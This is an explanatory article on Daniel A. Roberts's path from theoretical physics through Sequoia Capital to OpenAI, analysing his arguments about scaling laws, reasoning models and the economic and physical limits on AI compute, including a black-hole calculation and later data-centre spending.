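# Daniel A. Roberts at Sequoia Capital and his views on the AI industry

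## From theoretical physics to Sequoia Capital and OpenAI

Daniel A. Roberts is a theoretical physicist who works on artificial intelligence at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Until spring 2024 he was an AI Fellow at Sequoia Capital, a Californian venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few of them will become very valuable. Sequoia published his main public statements on the AI industry. As a fellow, he wrote *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* (2023), an essay on what physics implies about the more extreme scenarios for AI. He was still a fellow, but about to leave for OpenAI, when two of the firm's partners interviewed him for *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI* (2024). He was an OpenAI researcher by the time he gave the conference talk *9 Years to AGI?* (2025), whose title refers to artificial general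 intelligence, or AI that can do whatever intellectual work people do.

### Physics, a startup and a book

Roberts majored in physics and in electrical and computer engineering at Duke University, where he worked on invisibility cloaks, devices that steer light around an object. He then studied at Cambridge and Oxford on a Marshall scholarship. His doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was titled "CHAOS, Holography, And Other Science", according to *Daniel Roberts, PhD*, a profile by the Hertz Foundation, a charity that helped to fund his doctorate. He studied what happens to information that falls into a black hole, which scrambles the information very quickly without destroying it. Roberts analysed this scrambling both as a form of chaos and as a kind of computation, asking how many elementary steps it would take to reproduce the result. He went on to a research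 post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and then to Facebook AI Research in New York.

He had encountered AI much earlier, in an undergraduate course that taught systems of hand-written rules. He "sort of wrote it off", he told Sequoia Capital, because the rules seemed to him to have little to do with intelligence. In Britain in 2010 or 2011 he came across machine learning, in which a flexible program adapts itself to examples, and recognised methods he knew from physics. In 2012 he founded Diffeo with John Frank and Max Kleiman-Weiner, whom he had met through the Hertz fellowship. The company made software that suggested relevant material to people while they wrote documents. Roberts was its chief technology officer, and he stayed on as a principal researcher when the business software company Salesforce bought it in 2019.

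He also wrote *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* with the physicist Sho Yaida, based on research the two did with the mathematician Boris Hanin. The book studies neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, using the methods physicists use to explain how a gas behaves without following each molecule. He has stayed involved in academic physics through a visiting post at MIT, which began in September 2020 according to The Org's *Daniel A. Roberts*, a third-party career profile.

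### The AI Fellow at Sequoia

Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, brought Roberts to the firm, where he did research and looked for a company to start. Roberts was not an investing partner. The byline of the 2023 essay lists him as an AI Fellow and a researcher at MIT, and neither he nor Sequoia credits him with an investment when describing his time there. Venture firms often host people who may found a business that the firm can later fund, and his post seems to have been a similar arrangement with more scientific research.

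On his website, danintheory, Roberts writes that he "tried and failed" to found the company, which would have been a sequel to Diffeo. He does not say what it would have sold. The closest he comes to an explanation is his remark in the 2024 interview that he and Maguire had been looking for a startup with the right mix of scientific questions and commercial sense, which suggests that they did not find one. He continued his research, and lists among his recent topics the pruning of large language models (removing parts of a model to make it smaller) and scaling laws, which he discusses in most of his public arguments.

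Sequoia has not published Roberts's start date. The colleague who introduced him at the 2025 talk recalled that the two had sat across from each other for "about a year year and a half". Roberts moved to OpenAI in May 2024, which would put his arrival at Sequoia between late 2022 and spring 2023. The colleague was speaking from memory and gave only a rough figure, but it fits with the 2023 essay, which lists Roberts's Sequoia title.

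### Scaling laws, reinforcement learning and test-time compute

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, and training is the process that sets them. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the model works through an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict what comes next. Researchers express how wrong its predictions are as a single number, the loss. They call the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model its compute. A scaling law connects the two: it is a regularity by which a model's error falls predictably as compute, data or model size grows. In its simplest form it reads

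loss ∝ C^(−a)

where C is compute and a is a small positive number that researchers fit to the results of earlier training runs. Suppose that a = 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which is about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much. Improvement is steady, in other words, but the bill for it rises very steeply, and people who expect scaling to continue and people who expect it to stop can both appeal to the same formula. Nor does the formula give the practical value of a lower loss. Roberts made this point himself in the 2024 interview, when he said that it was hard to translate the loss into actual capabilities.

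Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. Much depends on the scoring. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI’s Act o1* (2024), an essay for founders and investors, points out that a computer can play a game of Go to the end to determine who wins, or run code to check whether it works, but has no such test for the first draft of an essay or a travel itinerary.

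Test-time compute, also called inference-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses to work out an answer. The standard example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo could beat the best human players only when it had time to simulate and compare many possible continuations, instead of playing the first move its training suggested.

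OpenAI brought these ideas together in o1, a "reasoning" model released in September 2024. Its developers used RL to improve the chains of thought that the model writes before it answers. According to *九年內實現AGI?*, a Chinese translation of Roberts's 2025 talk, he began with two charts from the o1 announcement. The first showed scores on a mathematics test rising as OpenAI spent more compute on training, as anyone who trains models would expect. He presented the second chart as the exciting one, since scores also rose with the compute that the finished model spent thinking, which meant there was now another quantity to scale.

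### Reasoning and the partners

Roberts had apparently been making the case for reasoning at Sequoia well before o1 appeared. The colleague who introduced the 2025 talk said that Roberts had been "spreading the word about reasoning" to the firm for many years, then narrowed this to the past two or three, and spoke of having learned a lot from him. There is no reason to doubt the gist of this first-hand account, but it was a friendly introduction, and the colleague mentioned no investment or decision that had gone differently because of Roberts.

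*Generative AI's Act o1*, an essay Sequoia Capital published on October 9, 2024, does not mention Roberts, though it would be the natural place to look for his influence. It argues that a "reasoning layer" is the industry's next frontier and that "a new scaling law" has arrived with test-time compute. The researcher it cites is Noam Brown, also of OpenAI, who observed that thinking longer about the capital of Bhutan does not help, because one either knows it or does not.

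The essay still resembles what Roberts had said in the interview, recorded months before it appeared. He had explained test-time compute using games, which have a clear signal of winning and losing, so a program can simulate ahead and find out which moves are good. Some parts of mathematics, he said, may be constrained enough for the same approach. The essay builds its explanation on AlphaGo in much the same way. This does not show that the partners got the argument from Roberts. He attributed it to Brown, who, he said, had talked about it for a while before joining OpenAI, and his interviewer Pat Grady, one of the partners, already knew Brown's favourite example, a model that thinks long enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI had also released o1 the month before the essay, which was enough to prompt an AI investor to write about reasoning. The evidence supports only the claim that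 Roberts was one of the people from whom Sequoia's staff heard about the idea early.

### The move to OpenAI

Maguire, who had brought Roberts to Sequoia, also played a part in his leaving. While the two were trying to work out whether any startup made sense for Roberts, Maguire compared AI to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. As Roberts retold it to Sequoia Capital, physicists in the 1940s went there whatever else they had been doing, because "that was the place to be". Maguire said OpenAI was now that place for AI. Roberts then suggested that perhaps nobody needed a public Manhattan Project for AI, since OpenAI could be it.

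Roberts hedged the comparison repeatedly. Before repeating it, he said that it concerned scale and organisation, not the harm the bomb did. When the interviewer Sonya Huang, another partner, repeated "OpenAI as the Manhattan Project" with some delight, he worried that the line would be taken out of context. He started to say that physicists would want to work at OpenAI for many of the reasons that had drawn them to the bomb project, but broke off and proposed to leave it "as a nuanced thing rather than making broad claims". Sequoia nevertheless opened the episode with the remark. The printed version of that clip omits the words attributing the comparison to Maguire, and the summary above the transcript attributes to Roberts the view that AI may need an effort like the Manhattan Project and that OpenAI may turn out to be the institution for it. The full exchange shows only that Roberts found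 Maguire's recruiting argument persuasive enough to repeat but was uneasy about defending it.

His own reasons were more specific. He told the partners that he saw "high leverage to be had in the ideas", meaning ideas that go beyond making models larger, and that he didn't yet know what he would be working on. He also said the mood among theoretical physicists was approaching dread, because the quickest way to answer a physics question may be to work on AI and let the AI answer it. He was not sure how seriously anyone took this.

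Roberts had kept his plan to join OpenAI secret, but the news got out before he was ready. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2024* (2024) reports that the firm held AI Ascent, a private conference for about a hundred founders and researchers, in San Francisco on March 20, 2024, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attended. According to the introduction to the 2025 talk, the Sequoia partner Alfred Lin was on stage with Altman when he mentioned in passing that Dan was going to OpenAI. The colleague who told the story was watching Roberts at that moment and remembered seeing acute embarrassment on his face.

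He stayed at Sequoia for some weeks after that. The partners recorded their interview with him on what he called "probably" his second-to-last day. He mentioned that AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's model of protein structure, had just come out, which dates the interview to May 2024. Sequoia released it on October 22, when o1 was already public, and Huang added in her introduction that Roberts had become a core contributor to o1. He is very unlikely to have originated the project, though, because the press had been writing about it under an earlier name, Q*, since November 2023, and he joined OpenAI about four months before o1's release.

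At OpenAI he later led a team called Foundations of Reinforcement Learning, according to his own account on danintheory, though The Org lists him as its co-lead. In 2025 he described part of his work as developing a science of scaling for the new kinds of training. OpenAI researchers had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs before they finished training the model, and Roberts, who was not there at the time, cited this as the example to follow. He said researchers had to work out again what scaling means for RL and test-time compute. He now leads a group called Frontiers. His website names the group but does not describe it, and OpenAI has not made clear what the group does.

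### Whose interests

Sequoia is an investor in OpenAI. Maguire was recommending a company in which his firm held a stake when he told Roberts that OpenAI was the place to be, and Sequoia was praising its own investment when it wrote of "OpenAI's rightful place atop the model quality leaderboards". This doesn't make the judgments wrong, but Sequoia's agreement with Roberts about OpenAI counts for little as independent confirmation.

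The pressures on Roberts changed with his job. In 2023 he was looking for a company to found while working at Sequoia, which makes its money by funding founders. He ended his essay by saying that AI would need new ideas beyond pure scaling, and that this was a reason for founders, among others, to be optimistic. Concluding that only the richest laboratories could make progress would have suited neither him nor Sequoia. By the time of the interview he had accepted OpenAI's offer, and when asked about future GPT models he said, half joking, "let me represent my new company". Yet he also said that scaling would probably end within five years and that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might follow. That forecast was inconvenient for both Sequoia and OpenAI, which is some reason to think he was sincere.

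By 2025 he could speak less freely. He had expected this in the interview, when he said that in five months he might be able to make a better prediction but would probably not be allowed to share it. At the 2025 talk, he showed a slide about OpenAI's plans and told the audience that the company's communications staff had blacked out everything on it. He treated this as a joke, adding that he had been afraid they would black out the word "redacted" too.

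## The 2023 essay on the economic and physical limits of AI

*Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, which Roberts wrote in 2023, responds to a fear then spreading beyond specialists that an AI could improve itself until it was able to do anything, including killing everything alive. Roberts argues that people who imagine this should consider what is physically possible, not just what is logically possible. An AI model runs on chips, which cost money, use power, give off heat and take up room. No AI can therefore have unlimited computation, which Roberts thinks the godlike powers in the more extreme scenarios would require. He seems to have written the essay in the middle of the year or later, because he calls a *Time* article from March 2023 recent and puts Apple's market value at about $3 trillion, where it first closed on June 30.

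### Five more generations

Companies train large models on clusters of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Roberts puts the cost of a cluster that could train the best models of 2023 at around $100 million. He supposes that the next one will cost $1 billion and that each later generation will cost ten times more than the last. A few very large technology companies could pay $10 billion. He sees few companies that could pay more, since only about 150 in the world have a market value above $100 billion. He guesses that the United States government, which had a 2024 defence budget of $842 billion, could spend between $100 billion and $1 trillion. He concludes that companies have two or three generations left, which would take OpenAI to GPT-6 or GPT-7, and that humanity has five. The fifth would cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the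 world's economic output in 2022, and a sixth would cost about as much as that entire output.

Roberts calls this napkin arithmetic, and parts of it are loose. A company's market value is the price of all its shares, not the money it can spend. He also asks how much the world could spend on training a single model, but he estimates the price of the whole cluster. Suppose a $1 billion cluster lasts five years and one training run occupies it for three months. The run uses up about $50 million of the cluster's value, and the owner can train other models or serve customers the rest of the time. A cluster that earns money this way is much easier to finance than one that has to earn back its cost from a single model.

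His footnotes also suggest that the industry had already taken the first step. He describes a hypothetical cluster of 8 million GPUs, with a list price of about $500 billion, as roughly 360 times larger than the largest publicly known cluster. By that ratio, the real cluster would have had about 22,000 GPUs and cost about $1.4 billion.

Still, the count holds up as a rough estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, starts from electricity instead of money and finds that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold, or four more tenfold steps, before power and other limits stop them, probably well within a decade. Roberts stood by the argument in his 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, where he put it as a question about the "final GPT". He thought the economic limit would probably arrive before any shortage of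 GPUs or of room on the Earth's surface.

### Transistors, power and the speed of light

Roberts then considers whether better computers could get around the cost, starting with the chip. He uses the version of Moore's law in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, as it has since 1965. He cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink by only another factor of four before heat inside the chip starts to flip results at random. He does not say whether he means length or area. Reducing both length and width by a factor of four would fit sixteen times as many transistors on a chip, or four more doublings, while reducing area by that factor would allow only two. Either way, the limit is years away rather than decades. Another version of the law, which concerns the number of transistors on a chip at which each one is cheapest, has already failed, so denser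 chips no longer bring the savings they once did.

Larger clusters are difficult to power. Roberts's example server holds eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and draws about 10 kilowatts. His cluster of 8 million GPUs would require a million of these servers and 10 gigawatts, excluding cooling, which is about what New York City uses at its summer peak. He calls generating and delivering that much power "extremely nontrivial."

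The GPUs must also exchange results constantly, and the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the floor area. A signal in optical fibre takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre, during which a GPU completes several thousand clock cycles. Roberts acknowledges that light-based chips might help with density and that better algorithms might let distant parts of a machine work with less communication. He considers these limits serious but possibly temporary, so he turns next to one that engineering could not remove.

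### The black hole calculation

Any mass M becomes a black hole if it fits inside a sphere of radius

R = 2GM/c²

where G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Roberts leaves out the c², because physicists often choose units in which c equals 1. His server weighs 130 kilograms and fills 0.15 cubic metres, which makes it slightly less dense than water. Now pile N of them into a ball. The mass grows in proportion to N, and so does the radius R at which that mass would be a black hole. The actual radius of the ball grows only as the cube root of N, because volume has three dimensions to spread into. However small R is to begin with, it catches up:

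radius of the ball = 0.33 m × N^(1/3)

black hole radius = 1.9 × 10^(−25) m × N

The two are equal when N is about 2 × 10^36 servers, or nearly 2 × 10^37 GPUs, which is consistent with Roberts's figure of 10^37. The ball would weigh as much as 150 million Suns and, if centred on the Sun, would reach into the asteroid belt.

Forming the black hole would take the mass of some 50 trillion Earths, since turning the Earth's entire mass into servers of this kind would yield only about 4 × 10^23 GPUs. Other physical limits apply much sooner. An Earth's worth of servers at 10 kilowatts each would draw slightly more power than the Sun gives off, and a ball of electronics with many times the mass of Jupiter would be crushed by its own gravity long before it became a black hole. The black hole limit doesn't apply to GPUs spread thinly through space, but spreading them out brings back the problem of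 slow signals.

Roberts says he hopes it is obvious that nobody would bet on 10^37 GPUs existing. He chose black holes partly because he had researched them, and he opens the essay by describing them as the largest computers and perhaps the fastest. The calculation correctly proves that computation has some upper limit, but it doesn't help estimate where AI will actually stop, because the Sun's energy output alone sets a limit more than thirteen orders of magnitude lower.

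### Whether a limit makes AI safe

Roberts argues against recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI able to do AI research would design a better AI, which would design a better one still. He compares it to an investment that compounds, and replies that the cycle "will stop". He is right, but the people who take the idea most seriously agree. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, another Forethought work, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) call infinite progress implausible and then ask how much could happen before it ends. Roberts's own figures leave a great deal of room. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on something like 10^4 GPUs, and the number would have to double about 110 times to reach 10^37.

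Davidson and colleagues measure the room for growth in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. They estimate that a human learns over a lifetime using roughly 10^24 calculations, and they expect training GPT-6 to take about 10^29, which suggests that AI could become 100,000 times more efficient just by matching people. Because brains have biological constraints and people spend little of their lives studying, Davidson's team adds another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude and settles on about 13 in total for software. Better chips could add about 6 more before they reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase a bit of information. Making more chips could add 5 if solar power on Earth supplied the energy, and another 9 if people could capture all the Sun's energy. That makes 24 orders of magnitude on Earth and 33 with the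 whole Sun.

Davidson and colleagues call this a rough note, and their software figure is the midpoint of a wide range of guesses. They also set aside regulation and other human obstacles, and say that progress could slow long before it reached any physical limit. But even if their estimates are too high by several orders of magnitude, the remaining room for improvement would be far greater than the difference between GPT-2, which wrote grammatical nonsense, and GPT-4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts that difference at 5 or 6 orders of magnitude, not counting improvements made after training.

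The software estimate is the hardest to reconcile with Roberts's argument, because his limits all apply to hardware and an AI that found better training methods could improve without more GPUs. Whether this improvement would accelerate depends on returns to research. If twice the research effort yields at least twice the improvement, each generation of AI speeds up the next. Otherwise, the process fades out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives roughly even odds of acceleration. Roberts does not discuss the question, and his limits, based on the price of a cluster and the mass of a black hole, do not help answer it.

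The *Time* article he cites was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. Roberts quotes a passage that asks readers to imagine an alien civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than people. If a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 calculations, a brain does about 10^15 a second, which is close to the peak speed of one H100 GPU. Eight billion such minds running a million times faster would need 8 × 10^15 GPUs and about sixty times as much power as all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. With chips a million times more efficient, near the limit Davidson and colleagues describe, they would need about half the energy humanity uses now. Nobody could build Yudkowsky's civilisation with the hardware of 2023, but the laws of physics do not rule it out.

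His argument doesn't depend on the picture. In the same article he compares humanity facing a superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, a program that beats every human player and runs on a laptop. He worries about an opponent that plans much better than people do and has different goals. There is no reason to think such an opponent would need anything close to 10^37 GPUs.

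Roberts says that the physical limit probably doesn't matter to anyone who thinks of AI as a technology, even an incredibly transformative one, and matters only to those who imagine an infinitely powerful god. He considers several powers that such a god might have. He doubts that a physical limit would prevent an AI from answering any question from the sum of human knowledge or from "solving" science, since people do science with no GPUs at all. He writes "I really don't know" about whether a limit would prevent an AI from getting out of a laptop by using the internet to make artificial life, or from simulating someone so accurately that the person could not tell which was real, perhaps a billion times over, and torturing the copies. He suggests that somebody do the calculations for these two cases.

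They are the frightening items on the list, though, and he still concludes that physics can cut off the extreme end of AI risk. A rough calculation for the simulations does not support him. At one H100 per brain, a billion copies would need a billion GPUs and about a third of the world's electricity. That is far beyond any present company, but it is about 400 trillion times less than the Earth's mass would provide. (If a convincing copy had to include every molecule, the cost would be vastly higher, and Roberts might turn out to be right.)

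Roberts advises weighing the costs and benefits of AI as one would for other revolutionary technologies. This is sensible, but it is compatible with considerable alarm, since nuclear weapons also have physical limits. The essay works best against people who treat anything they can imagine as a serious possibility, and has little force against those who fear an AI that is merely much more capable than people.

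### The extreme case three years later

Roberts gave the cluster of 8 million GPUs, $500 billion and 10 gigawatts as an example of how hard it would be to keep building bigger. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a lease for a very similar project. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, the company will rent a site in Ohio for 20 years from SB Energy, which builds data centres and power plants and belongs to the Japanese investor SoftBank. At least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure will support the site, including a $33 billion power plant. OpenAI (2026) gives the computing capacity as about 8 gigawatts. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* that the total cost could exceed half a trillion dollars.

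The match is close in money and power, but the site is years from completion. The first 800 megawatts are due to start running in 2028, and OpenAI expects construction to continue through 2032. By then the GPUs will be several generations newer than the H100 and will do far more computation per watt. Another site gives an idea of the difference. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, from the data-centre tracking group Epoch AI, projects that the site will have computing power equal to 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, nearly two-thirds of Roberts's extreme case.

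The New Mexico site is part of Stargate, which OpenAI, SoftBank, the software company Oracle and others announced in January 2025. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026), they planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres and other infrastructure over four years, beginning in Abilene, Texas. The sum is the same as in Roberts's footnote, but it covers many sites rather than one cluster. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) reported in July that the project faced serious risks and that its organisers still had to show they could turn the plan into working infrastructure. However, Thomas (2026) reported in the *Cleanview Newsletter* that Texas issued a permit in November for 2.6 gigawatts of gas engines at a Stargate site where construction was well advanced.

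Figures for single sites can also be misleading. Collins (2026) reported in TechRadar that a 3.2-gigawatt campus OpenAI plans in Georgia will cost $30 billion, or about $9 billion per gigawatt. The Ohio estimate works out to $50 billion or more per gigawatt. The Georgia price presumably excludes most of the chips.

Company spending is even larger. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend a combined $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures quoted in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk (2026). The 2026 total is nearly as much as the annual defence budget that Roberts used to show how much a government could spend. The cost of training a model is different from both a company's yearly spending and the price of a site. If the Ohio site costs $500 billion and lasts five years, a three-month training run that uses the whole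 site will cost about $25 billion.

Roberts therefore underestimated how much private money would be available, and how soon. He thought spending of $100 billion and above was largely for governments, but OpenAI, while still private, has now contracted for a site in that range. It did this without paying for the site itself, and will pay only as finished capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. Nvidia, which will sell the chips, is using its credit to back the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option on about 3.75 more, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. If OpenAI leaves and SB Energy has to sell, Nvidia would reportedly cover a loss of up to $105 billion, Deutscher writes. OpenAI is probably near the limit of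 what it can raise alone if it needs a supplier to guarantee its rent on this scale.

Roberts's estimate of where the tenfold increases in spending would end still looks roughly right. The next increase after the Ohio project would cost $5 trillion, and the one after that would cost $50 trillion, half of what the world produced in 2022. Companies might be able to fund the first over many years if AI earned enough, but the second would require reorganising the world economy.

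He was also right about power, though he paid less attention to the people who would live near the power plants. A footnote allows for "artificial" limits on compute, which were a practical concern by late 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* quotes a March Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Texas had stopped issuing permits for data-centre gas plants for two months before it approved OpenAI's, and its governor-elect had promised during the campaign to pause all data-centre permits until the state had new safeguards. After candidates who favoured restrictions won in the November elections, OpenAI discussed revising the capacity it expects in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

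### What is left for founders

The count makes some economic sense of Roberts's closing claim that founders should welcome the need for ideas beyond compute. A method that cuts the required compute tenfold saves $90 million on a $100 million cluster and $90 billion on a $100 billion one, so good ideas gain value as clusters become more expensive. Such ideas also arrive quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, equivalent to one of Roberts's tenfold generations about every two years without new hardware.

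Founders will not necessarily be the ones to profit. A company with a 10-gigawatt site gains more from an efficient method than a startup with a few hundred GPUs, and it can hire the people likely to invent one. An investor who accepts Roberts's argument should look for small companies whose ideas are hard to copy or are useful without a giant cluster.

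## Scale, new ideas and whether neural networks can be understood

Roberts's optimism about founders depends on his view of how AI progresses, which he explained more fully in an interview with Sequoia Capital in May 2024. Pat Grady asked him whether the field swings like a pendulum, from a great idea to a race for scale and back to ideas when scaling gets too expensive. Roberts replied that there was "more of a synergy between the two". In his account, researchers in the 1980s and 1990s had many interesting ideas but too little compute to try them. When the compute arrived, laboratories such as DeepMind went back to the old papers, and the results made scale look like the only thing that mattered. When compute runs short, people return to thinking, and ideas seem to matter most again.

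His best example is the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier language models usually processed a passage one word at a time, so each step could start only after the previous one finished. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage together, which is the kind of work GPUs do best. Roberts thought other designs might do the same job in an ideal world, but the transformer was a good idea because it suited the machines people had. Chipmakers have since adapted GPUs to suit transformers, which makes it harder for other designs to compete.

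Later evidence supports him. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments and other published results accounted for less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the rest came from replacing older networks, which processed text one word at a time, with transformers, whose advantage starts small and grows with the amount of compute.

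### The Bitter Lesson

Roberts contrasted his view with "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", a passage Pandey quotes in *Taking the Bitter Lesson Seriously*. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving, while methods that rely on expert knowledge improve only as fast as experts can write it down. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* gives the usual example of chess, where brute-force search on special hardware beat programs with built-in chess knowledge. The lesson is bitter because building in knowledge is satisfying and often helps for a while.

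Roberts summarised the essay as saying that ideas don't matter and that scale always beats them, though he added that it says "a bunch of things". Sutton's own position is milder. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", as long as these can use more computation. The transformer is such an algorithm, so Sutton and Roberts agree more than Roberts's summary suggests.

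They also both doubt that larger language models will be enough. Sutton calls these models both a positive example of his lesson, because they could absorb the whole internet, and a negative one, because the internet is finite and consists of human knowledge. When Sonya Huang suggested that laboratories could generate synthetic data instead, he called it "a big mistake", since any simulation is tiny compared with the world. She objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, with good results. Khurram Javed, Sutton's business partner, replied that engineers must keep correcting the simulator, so human effort is still the bottleneck. That is a fair point about cost, but it doesn't make the method a mistake for companies that can afford the engineers. Sutton and Javed's own company, Oak Lab, wants to build agents that learn continually from experience, and Sutton mentioned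 that he had talked to the partners that day about investing.

Roberts illustrated what scale leaves out with his 19-month-old son, who was starting to speak in sentences after hearing far fewer words than a language model is trained on. If the boy heard 20,000 words a day, he would have heard about 12 million, while a model trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) has processed tens of thousands of times as many. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a toddler also sees, touches and gets answers from his parents, and evolution has prepared his brain for language. Roberts acknowledged that the two are very different systems, but he still thought closing the gap would take "non-trivial ideas". It is hard to see how scaling alone could close it, since scaling means training on even more text.

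### Where scaling laws come from

Roberts also suggested that scaling laws may come from the data, with the architecture mattering little as long as it "isn't sick in some way". He had studied this with Alexander Maloney and James Sully in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), published around the time he moved to Sequoia. They built a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly, to find out what properties the data must have for a scaling law to appear.

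The main idea is that data vary along many directions, some much more important than others. In a collection of photographs, overall brightness varies a great deal and the fine texture of a wall hardly at all. Rank the directions by how much the data vary along them. In many natural datasets the variation falls off as a power of the rank i:

variation along direction i ∝ i^(−(1+α))

where α is a positive number that depends on the data. Roughly speaking, a model with N parameters can learn N of these directions if it has enough examples. Its error is what remains in all the others, and adding up that tail gives

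loss ∝ N^(−α)

The scaling law is therefore another form of the power law in the data. If α is 0.5, a model needs four times as many parameters to halve its error.

The number of training examples, T, limits learning in the same way, so whichever of N and T is smaller holds the model back. It is best to increase both together, as Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) had also found experimentally in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Compute, C, grows roughly as N times T. When both increase together, the loss falls as C^(−α/2), which is the usual scaling law for compute with a = α/2.

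The model also predicts that performance eventually levels off with scale, because a real dataset's power law covers only a limited range of directions. A neural network can extend that range by combining its inputs in nonlinear ways, but not indefinitely. This limit is separate from the economic one in Roberts's 2023 essay, because it would apply even if compute were free.

The calculation does not show when a language model will reach that point, because it uses a network whose inner features are random and fixed, while real networks learn their features. Data also cannot be the whole explanation, because Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers and the older networks improve at different rates as compute grows. Still, the history of language models fits Roberts's emphasis fairly well. Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that since GPT-2, researchers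 have mostly changed the data, the training objectives and the scale rather than the architecture. Choosing what data to remove is also an idea, as when one early cleaning of web text cut 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes by removing repeated passages, cookie notices and similar text.

### The five-year forecast

Grady asked Roberts what excited him about the next five months, five years and five decades. Roberts said that people had been scaling for about five years, since GPT-2, and that he imagined scaling would "terminate" within the next five. It might end in a utopia where money no longer mattered, in which case Sequoia would have to close its funds and return "monopoly money" to its investors. Or AI might turn out to need lots of new ideas, and perhaps there would be another AI winter. He called such speculation scary, and said only that something would be "interestingly different".

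The forecast can be judged in May 2029. Almost any future fits one of these outcomes, so the only part that could really prove wrong is the claim that scaling will end. Whether it does depends on what scaling means. If it means spending more on compute, there was no sign of an end by December 2026, when the largest technology companies were still raising their capital spending steeply. If it means the method that led from GPT-2 to GPT-4, where most of the improvement came from pre-training ever larger models on more text, Roberts was right well before 2029. OpenAI released o1 four months after the interview, and laboratories began putting much more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

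Pandey, who was at OpenAI in February 2025, recalls that the team behind o1 was running out of training tasks every few weeks as it scaled up RL. A shortage of tasks is a different problem from a shortage of chips or text, and solving it takes ingenuity as well as money. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, also expected 2025 to be the year of reasoning. But the title of his Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, expresses much more confidence in the ideas already available than Roberts had.

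Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, holds a view closer to Roberts's. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years. He now runs a smaller laboratory, which would benefit if ideas mattered more than the size of a computing cluster.

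The new method has lasted better than many expected. *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a September conversation with three researchers, is subtitled "We're nowhere near the ceiling." According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (张), a Chinese account of the debate, one of the three, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra, explained why RL had worked so well. Millidge said that before RL begins, training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to its final performance. RL then gives the model a single piece of information about each attempt, whether it was right, so the useful signal doesn't get lost among thousands of unimportant words.

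Millidge also said that a model eventually stops improving if researchers keep training it from the same base, so they have to pre-train a new base. RL therefore supplements pre-training rather than replacing it. Charlie O'Neill, another of the three, compared AI with Moore's law, whose smooth curve is made up of many separate inventions. Explaining what might prevent an intelligence explosion by 2036, he worried that AI would need new basic techniques that existing systems could not invent.

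With two and a half years to go, the need for new ideas looks like the most likely of Roberts's three outcomes, although the ideas have so far created new ways to use compute instead of reducing the demand for it. Neither the utopia nor the winter has arrived. Record investment makes a winter look unlikely, but it would make one more painful if revenues disappointed.

### Removing the deeper layers

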